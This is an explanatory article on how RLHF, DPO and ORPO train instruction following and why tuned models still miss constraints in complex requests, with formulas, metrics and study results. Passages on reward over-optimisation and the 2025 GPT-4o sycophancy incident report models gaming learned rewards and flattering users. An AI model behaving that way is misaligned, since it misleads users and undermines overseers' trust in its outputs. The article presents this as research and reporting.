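# RLHF, DPO and ORPO for instruction following, and why tuned models still miss parts of complex instructions

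## Instructions, constraints and what counts as following them

Instruction following is a language model's ability to answer a written request in the way the request asks. After its initial training on very large amounts of text, a model can continue a passage plausibly but has no particular tendency to carry out a request. Developers add that tendency with further training, part of which often uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Three methods that learn from such judgements are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). All three improve instruction following, but the resulting models still miss parts of requests that make several demands at once. OpenAI reported this problem in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and researchers are still building harder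 tests for it. *ComplexIF* (2026) is one of the latest.

### What the training changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until the pick is a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y to an instruction x is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

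P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products shrink quickly. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm instead, which turns the product into a sum.

The instruction reaches the model as tokens too. In their survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2024) describe the usual approach as flattening everything into one long sequence, which they say tends to lose things a human reader would catch, such as negations, warnings and limits on the output. Nothing in the sequence marks one phrase as a rule and another as background, so the model has to learn the difference.

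Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to teach a model to follow instructions. Developers collect instructions with example answers and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each example answer. The standard version gives every token of the answer equal weight, whether it is a digit of a phone number the user asked for or the word "the". The training objective has no separate term for whether the answer follows the instruction, so the model learns a requirement only to the extent that the example answers meet it and their tokens show it.

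SFT shows the model only good answers. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same instruction, and a person or another model marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. RLHF, DPO and ORPO use these labels in different ways to change how likely the model is to produce each answer.

### What a constraint is

Suppose a manufacturer gives a model this instruction: "Write a recall notice in exactly three paragraphs, under 120 words, give the recall date, do not apologise, and end with the phone number." It contains a task, writing a recall notice, and five constraints. *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as the main objective and the constraints as conditions on features of the output such as length, content or style. *ComplexIF* makes the same distinction, using "carrier task" for the request that remains when all output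 constraints are removed.

A constraint is one separately checkable requirement, and a complex instruction is one with several constraints that must all hold in the same answer. Users rarely list their constraints, so someone has to separate them, and the number of constraints depends partly on who does this. Ferraz and colleagues had GPT-4 split real requests into tasks and constraints, and when they reviewed 302 of the results by hand, they had to correct or rewrite 42.4% of them.

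A simple program can check some constraints, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. These are called format, verifiable or hard constraints. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of 541 prompts that uses 25 kinds of these constraints. Semantic, or soft, constraints need judgement. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example where the standard is unclear.

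In the recall notice, the paragraph count, the word limit and the closing phone number are format constraints. The ban on apologies is semantic. A program could search for "sorry" and "apologise", but it would pass a notice that "deeply regrets the distress we have caused" and fail one that says "we do not apologise for acting quickly". The date requirement has elements of both kinds. A program can find a known date, but somebody has to read the sentence to see whether the notice presents it as the date of the recall or the date of manufacture. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) leaves out doubtful cases by prompting a model to list only explicit requirements that code can check by matching or counting.

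*WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) sorts the constraints in real chat requests more finely, into eight types based on what they are about, including length, persona, tone, and things to include or avoid. The split between format and semantic constraints matters more for training because it concerns how to check whether an answer meets a constraint, and a reward has to come from some kind of check.

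### Constraints that depend on one another

The five constraints of the recall notice simply stand side by side. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, call this arrangement "And" and set it beside more structured ones in their test, ComplexBench. In a "Chain" the model completes several tasks in order, each with its own constraints: write the notice, then translate it into Spanish, then cut the translation to a single text message. In a "Selection" a condition decides which constraints apply: if the product is a food, give the batch number, otherwise give the serial number. Either can contain the other, or further copies of itself. (An instruction with one constraint is "Single".)

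The structure affects the scoring. Wen and colleagues count a check as failed if it depends on another failed check. If a model takes the wrong branch and gives a serial number for a jar of peanut butter, it makes little sense to award marks for formatting the number neatly. In a Chain, a fault in the first task counts against all the later ones.

Even "And" constraints are independent only in the sense that missing one does not automatically mean missing another. They all apply to the same text, so meeting one can make another harder to meet. A date, a phone number and a third paragraph all add words, which makes it harder to stay within a word limit.

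Wen and colleagues sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a chat service with more than a million daily users, and found that the everyday ones had fairly simple structures while the professional ones included more Selection and nesting. Surge AI, which supplies training data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, gives the example of a weekly restaurant rota with 18 interlocking constraints, many of which matter only in combination. It also lists unstated constraints, such as not assigning pork preparation to staff whose religion forbids it.

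### Two ways to count success

Imagine two answers to the recall instruction.

| Constraint | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three paragraphs | met | met |
| Under 120 words | met (104 words) | missed (131 words) |
| Gives the recall date | met | met |
| Does not apologise | missed | met |
| Ends with the phone number | met | met |

The per-constraint rate is the share of all individual constraints that the answers satisfy, here eight out of ten, or 80%. The all-constraints rate is the share of answers that satisfy every constraint in their instruction, here zero. If both faults were in the second answer, the per-constraint rate would still be 80%, but the first answer would satisfy every constraint and the all-constraints rate would rise to 50%. With five constraints per instruction, a per-constraint rate of 80% can occur with any all-constraints rate from zero to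 80%, depending on how the misses are distributed across answers.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, give the formulas for m instructions with n constraints each. Let s(i, j) be 1 if the answer to instruction i satisfies constraint j, and 0 otherwise. Then:

per-constraint rate = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j)

all-constraints rate = (1 / m) × Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i, j)

The product in the second formula does the damage, since a single zero wipes out the whole answer.

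Papers use different names for these scores. Jiang and colleagues call them soft and hard satisfaction rates, and Lior and colleagues call them soft and strict scores. Zhou and colleagues use "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy, which is confusing because their "instruction" is a single constraint. Papers also average the scores differently. Zhou and colleagues pool all constraints, so a prompt with three constraints counts three times as much as a prompt with one. Lior and colleagues first calculate the share of constraints met in each request, then average those shares.

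On the real user requests that Ferraz and colleagues collected, the original GPT-4 met 91.9% of constraints but satisfied every constraint on only 78.8% of instructions. A developer could accurately advertise either figure, but the second is more relevant to someone who has to publish the recall notice, because both answers in the table need more work before publication.

### How anyone checks an answer

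A few lines of code can check a format constraint. A program can split the notice at blank lines and count the pieces, count the words, and compare the last characters with the phone number. The result is the same every time, though not always right. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with a set phrase. If the model puts the phrase in bold, the formatting marks break an exact match and the program reports a failure. They therefore compute a second, loose score, which tries eight versions of each answer, with and without the bold marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. The loose score accepts the bold phrase, but it can also accept answers that break the constraint. A 124-word recall notice with a six-word headline would pass the loose test for "under 120 words", because removing the headline leaves 118.

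Checking answers with a program also doesn't show why an answer failed, so the pass rate counts different kinds of failure the same way. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a constraint that forbids a particular letter. GPT-5.2 failed this constraint 493 times, and 443 of those answers explained that the demand was infeasible, using the forbidden letter in the explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed it 628 times, and 566 of those answers were ordinary attempts that broke the rule.

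To check a semantic constraint, researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the instruction and the answer. Lior and colleagues ask the judge a separate yes-or-no question about whether the answer satisfies each constraint. Both LLM judges and people make mistakes at this task. Ferraz and colleagues had two pools of crowd workers label 982 constraints as met or not met, and the pools agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Measured against labels the team settled themselves, the best judge, GPT-4-Turbo with step-by-step reasoning, scored 79.0 on a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The two sets of crowd labels scored 85.1 and 80.0.

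Newer judges do better, at least on clear cases. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models as judges of answers that other models had deliberately written to obey or break a single constraint. The judges were right 91.5% to 94.9% of the time. They caught over 98% of violations but recognised only 85% to 91% of the answers that complied. The task was fairly easy, because Canaverde and colleagues had already removed constraints on which judges often disagreed, and an answer written to break a rule probably breaks it more plainly than an accidental slip does.

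These errors matter more for the all-constraints rate. The judge that was best at recognising compliance did so 91.1% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would correctly pass an answer that met five constraints on all five only about 63% of the time (0.911⁵). The true figure may be higher because errors probably cluster on the vaguer constraints, but judge errors could still account for part of any measured failure on complex instructions.

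One remedy is to match each constraint to a suitable checker. When a rule can determine whether a constraint is met, Wen and colleagues have a language model extract the relevant part of the answer and then run a program on it. On these checks, this raised agreement with human reviewers from 82.0% for the language-model judge alone to 95.4%. Only 17% of the checks in their comparison were of this kind, and the rest still depended on the judge.

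### How often people ask for several things at once

Ferraz and colleagues estimate that about 30% of real requests to language models contain constraints. The estimate comes from their work on RealInstruct, a set of requests that users had sent to AI assistants. They removed requests that were about code or not in English, and kept only the first message of each conversation. A classifier found constraints in 44% of the remaining requests, and human reviewers found them in 30% of a subset. But the reviewers' guidelines describe that subset as requests the classifier had already flagged. If so, the share among all requests would be closer to 13% (30% of 44%), plus any the classifier missed. The 30% is therefore a rough estimate, and possibly too high.

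Instructions inside software are more demanding. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 prompts that developers had written into programs on GitHub, and used a language model to label their parts. Only 27.4% had no constraints. The average was 2.28 constraints, and nearly 14% of prompts had five or more, so the recall notice is towards the upper end but far below the maximum of 155. The study defines constraints broadly, including style and design requirements as well as prohibitions, and developers refine these prompts over time, which chat users seldom do. Still, software often passes a model's answer straight to another program, with nobody there to notice a missing phone number.

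### Preferred answers and complete answers

A preference pair for the recall notice might contain one answer that is warm and well organised but opens with a forbidden apology, and another that is stiff but meets all five constraints. An annotator in a hurry may well choose the first. The training data would then record that it was better, but not that it broke a rule or that the annotator liked the tone and never checked for an apology. A more careful annotator, working down a list, would choose the second, but the data would still hold only one label for the pair.

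Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers that people favour. This improves instruction following, because people often favour answers that follow instructions. But a user who gives a complex instruction needs one answer to meet every requirement, and people can prefer an answer to the alternative even if it misses one. Tuned models can therefore still fail on complex instructions.

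## RLHF: training against a reward learned from human comparisons

RLHF is the oldest of the three methods. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the language model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. People judge only a sample of answers, and the reward model scores the rest.

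### From video clips to instructions

Part of the original motivation for RLHF was to save human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

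*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned from examples. But summarising is a single task, and its requirements hardly change from one post to the next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used much the same procedure to train InstructGPT on the varied requests that customers typed into OpenAI's service.

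### Demonstrations and rankings

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a model trained on internet text, in versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers after a screening test that checked, among other things, how well the candidates' rankings agreed with the researchers'. They first trained the models with ordinary SFT on about 13,000 prompts with answers that labellers had written.

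In the second step, the labellers ranked between four and nine answers, mostly from the SFT models, from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36, minus any ties. Ranking produces many pairs with little labelling effort, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, matching the training answers too closely and doing worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved the problem.

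The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To save money, the team collected only one label for most comparisons, so the data rarely shows where a second labeller would have chosen differently.

### Turning rankings into a score

Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They replaced its final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for an instruction x and an answer y. They also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but its training could be unstable.

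The labellers never gave the reward model a target number to match, only an order. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, because only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

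Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt with K ranked answers, the loss is:

loss(θ) = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters, y_w for the answer in a pair that the labeller ranked higher, and y_l for the other one. The sum runs over all the pairs from the prompt, and dividing by their number stops long rankings from counting more than short ones. Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. In the example above, if the labeller preferred A, the pair contributes −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller preferred B, it contributes −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and training changes the scores more. The loss has no term for individual constraints, since each label records only which answer was better.

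To test whether the scores reflected more than particular labellers' tastes, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had not seen and 72.4% of those made by the labellers they were trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

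### Training against the score

The third step needs no new labels. The training software takes one of about 31,000 customer prompts, the language model writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. Training aims to maximise this objective:

objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(x′)]

- φ stands for the parameters of the language model in training, and π_RL(y | x) is the probability that this model gives to answer y.
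- π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the frozen SFT model gives to the same answer. This frozen copy is the reference model.
- The first E is an average over prompts and the model's own answers to them. The second is an average over passages x′ from GPT-3's original training text.
- β and γ set the strength of the two additions to the reward. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 and 27.8.

The term with β is a penalty for differing from the SFT model. Researchers call it the KL penalty because its average size depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the software can apply the penalty to each token, whereas the reward model scores only the complete answer.

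If training makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 13,800 times more likely (1.1¹⁰⁰). The natural logarithm of that is about 9.5, which multiplied by 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.19. An answer with a reward of 1.2 would score about 1.01 after the penalty, still well above a rival at 0.4. At this setting, the penalty allows large changes as long as they increase the reward by more than the penalty.

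According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from settling on one kind of answer and keeps answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more reliable. The penalty's strength, β, needs tuning. When Ouyang and colleagues varied it, people gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with β at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

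The γ term mixes some of the original training text into RLHF training. Without it, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Raising β to 100 times its usual value did not fix this, but adding the γ term recovered much of the lost performance.

### What PPO's clipping does

InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to maximise the objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a general reinforcement learning method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

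Each round of InstructGPT's PPO training began with a batch of 512 answers. For every token, PPO estimates an "advantage", which is how much better the result was than expected at that point in the answer. The expected result comes from a separate value model, which started as a copy of the reward model. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

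But a single batch is a small and noisy sample, and a large change based on it can ruin the model. PPO therefore compares each token's current probability with its probability under the model that wrote the batch. If ρ is the first divided by the second and A is the advantage, the token contributes:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. In InstructGPT ε was 0.2, so the range ran from 0.8 to 1.2. If a token started with a probability of 0.30 and has a positive advantage, raising its probability increases its term in the objective until the probability reaches 0.36, after which the term is flat. With a negative advantage, there is no further gain from lowering the probability below 0.24.

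Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in the right direction, but keeps the penalty for moving it in the wrong one. For example, all tokens share the same parameters, so an update meant for other tokens might raise the probability of a token with a negative advantage from 0.30 to 0.45. The unclipped value is then the smaller one, so the objective still pushes the probability back down.

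Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the procedure on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε set to 0.2. It fell to −0.39 when updates had no limit, largely because training went badly wrong on one task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to an older way of limiting updates that takes more computation.

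The KL penalty is still useful alongside clipping because it penalizes the model's total distance from the SFT model. Clipping only limits how much change the training objective rewards on one batch, and InstructGPT trained on about 500 batches, so small steps could add up to a large change.

### What the labellers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues ran their main test on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labellers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with examples of instructions being followed, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT to that version 71% of the time (±4 points). They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the largest GPT-3.

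GPT-3 had no instruction training, so these figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model better isolates the effect of RLHF. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time, which suggests that training on human comparisons added a good deal to what the model had learned from demonstrations.

Labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction, for example "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." InstructGPT satisfied these constraints more often than GPT-3, in results that combine all three model sizes. The reward model learned only from the rankings, not from the yes-or-no answers, so RLHF could improve performance on these constraints only to the extent that labellers ranked responses that met them higher.

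The form had one box for constraints, no matter how many the instruction contained. The results show that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following constraints, but they can't show how often the models met each individual constraint or how performance changed as the number of constraints grew.

### The failure OpenAI reported in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues noticed some "simple mistakes" when they used the largest model themselves. Its performance degraded when an instruction contained multiple explicit constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also degraded with constraints that are hard for language models, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences.

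This is compatible with the result from the yes-or-no question, because InstructGPT can follow constraints better than GPT-3 and still do worse on instructions with three constraints than on instructions with one. But the remark is an informal observation with no failure rate. The film example is also ambiguous, since a model might list a film from 1946 because it lost track of the decade or because it could not recall ten films that fit. Only the first would clearly be a failure to follow the instruction.

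The authors suggest causes for two other mistakes on the same list. The model sometimes accepted a false premise, as when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and they suspected that the training data had too few such prompts. It also hedged too much on simple questions. They attributed this partly to having told labellers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, a preference the reward model probably learned. They did not suggest a cause for the model's trouble with multiple constraints.

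A shortage of data is a less obvious explanation here than for false premises. According to labels on the reward model's training prompts, 26.3% contained explicit constraints other than safety ones. But that figure counts prompts with one constraint together with prompts that have several, so complex instructions could still have been rare.

### When a higher reward means a worse answer

A reward model imperfectly represents human judgement, so some of the high-scoring answers that reinforcement learning finds will be ones the model overrates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the predicted reward lowers the true reward. Christiano and colleagues saw an early example in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not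 to score them, and played endless identical rallies.

Measuring this with people would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of them to train other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against these smaller reward models and tracked both scores. As training went on, the "true" score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score increasingly overstated it.

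The curve for reinforcement learning fitted a simple formula:

R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

R is the gain in the true score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far from the start. If the formula still holds at that distance, training for long enough past the peak erases the entire gain.

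Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger did not make over-optimisation worse.

In these experiments, the KL penalty helped no more than stopping training earlier would have, because the true score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. It fits the poor ratings that InstructGPT received without a penalty, since a model trained for a fixed time with nothing to slow it down could have moved past the point where its true score was highest.

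Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar pattern with real people, whose labels can go wrong in ways that an artificial judge cannot fully reproduce. Light training against their reward model improved the summaries, but heavy training made them worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports over-optimisation in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

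Length is one feature a reward model can overrate. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. Gao and colleagues mention that models in the InstructGPT setting sometimes produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. A model with that tendency could easily exceed a 120-word limit. Neither team counted missed constraints, so their results suggest how over-optimisation could cause this failure but don't show that it did.

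### Learned rewards in 2025 and 2026

Leading laboratories no longer rely on the InstructGPT procedure alone. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how training after pretraining has changed. In 2022 and 2023, developers used a single sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2024, developers who published their methods were using SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer, while developers of closed models used many stages of RLHF. In 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became the main focus, and in 2026 some developers began training several specialist models and combining them into one.

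Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in November 2026, that reasoning models trained extensively on verifiable rewards still undergo large amounts of RLHF. A program can check a sum, but it cannot easily judge whether an explanation is clear. The RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* adds that developers now combine different kinds of reward, including rubrics, and seldom separate learned rewards neatly from verifiable ones. Neither source establishes how much weight each laboratory gives to learned rewards.

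An incident at OpenAI shows how much that weighting can matter. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal". The ratings were often useful, but a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked an answer.

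## DPO: learning from comparisons without a separate reward model

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used four models at once: the language model in training, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value model. The language model also had to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the first two models and learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the same objective that RLHF maximises.

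DPO was much faster than PPO when Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models on about 60,000 preference pairs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. DPO took nine hours, while PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss

Leaving out InstructGPT's γ term, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises, for each instruction x:

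E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average E runs over answers that π itself writes, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the same answers, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising:

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β] = E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1 over all possible answers. They don't, so let Z(x) be their actual sum and divide by it:

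π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Training cannot change Z(x), which depends only on the reference model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

This model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. For two answers with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 and a β of 0.1, the odds of the first against the second grow by a factor of exp(0.8/0.1), or about 3,000.

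Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but they could not easily use it, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers that are 100 tokens long. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF uses to turn rewards into preference probabilities, needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. The probability of a preference then depends only on the two language models. The last step is to put the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible:

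loss(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

Here E averages over the preference pairs, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. This is the loss for training a reward model, except that the implicit reward, β log(π_θ / π_ref), replaces the reward model's score. If the model starts as a copy of the reference model, an answer's implicit reward is β times the change in its log-probability since training began.

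In principle, the substitution loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has an equivalent in this form, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent if, for each instruction, they differ by the same amount on every answer, because such a difference changes neither the preferences nor the best model. The proof shows only that the formula can represent the right reward, and a finite set of pairs may not be enough to identify it.

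### What each training step does

Training software changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient:

∇loss = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x))]

The symbol r̂ is the implicit reward. The second bracket pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The σ term in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.38 when the chosen answer leads by 0.5, below 0.01 when it leads by 5, and 0.62 when the rejected answer leads by 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

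DPO applies one weight to each whole answer. If the chosen recall notice contains an apology that the prompt forbids, the gradient pushes up the probability of the apology along with the rest of the notice.

The constant β also sets the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF. In DPO it determines how far the probabilities must move before a pair's weight shrinks. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, which widens the gap between them by 5. With β at 0.1, the margin between the implicit rewards is 0.5 and the pair keeps most of its initial weight. With β at 0.5, the margin is 2.5 and the weight falls to 0.08, so the model stays closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. Ivison and colleagues tried three values and chose 0.01, which allows much larger changes.

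### The same loss with a less likely answer

The loss depends on the gap between the two changes in log-probability and ignores where either one ends up. With β at 0.1, these two outcomes are equally good:

| | Change for chosen answer | Change for rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Second outcome | −3 | −8 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In the first outcome, the chosen answer has become about seven times more likely. In the second, it has become 20 times less likely, and the loss is just as low because the rejected answer has become about 3,000 times less likely. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so the probability removed from these two has moved to other answers, and the label contains no information about those.

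The average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, such as the same reply in different words. They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers.

They produced both kinds in very small experiments. A model had to say whether it agreed with a statement, and DPO trained it on a single prompt with one-token replies. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

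In their explanation, a model scores each possible next token by comparing an internal vector for the text so far with that token's vector. A DPO step moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common, and the remainder can point towards a token with quite a different meaning.

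*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. A model that gives the first answer 0.1, the second zero and the third 0.9 has the lowest possible DPO loss. RLHF's objective rules that model out because its KL penalty covers every answer the model might write and would be infinite here. Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the example is exaggerated. But in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO also raised the probability of one answer that the preference data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23.

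### Pairs that differ in one detail

The obvious way to teach a constraint is to use a pair of answers that differ only in whether they meet it. A developer might take a good recall notice, delete the closing phone number, and mark the original as chosen and the edited copy as rejected. Each token before the deletion has the same probability in both answers, so these tokens cancel in the DPO loss, and the pair trains the model only on the ending.

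The situation is more complicated when the difference comes early. Suppose the notices differ by one word in the first sentence and are identical after that. The loss falls when the model makes the shared text less likely after the rejected word than after the chosen one. But the model processes the two nearly identical contexts in nearly the same way, so lowering the text's probability in one can easily lower it in the other. According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug*, a 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues, had already suggested pairs with few edits between them as a cause of likelihood displacement.

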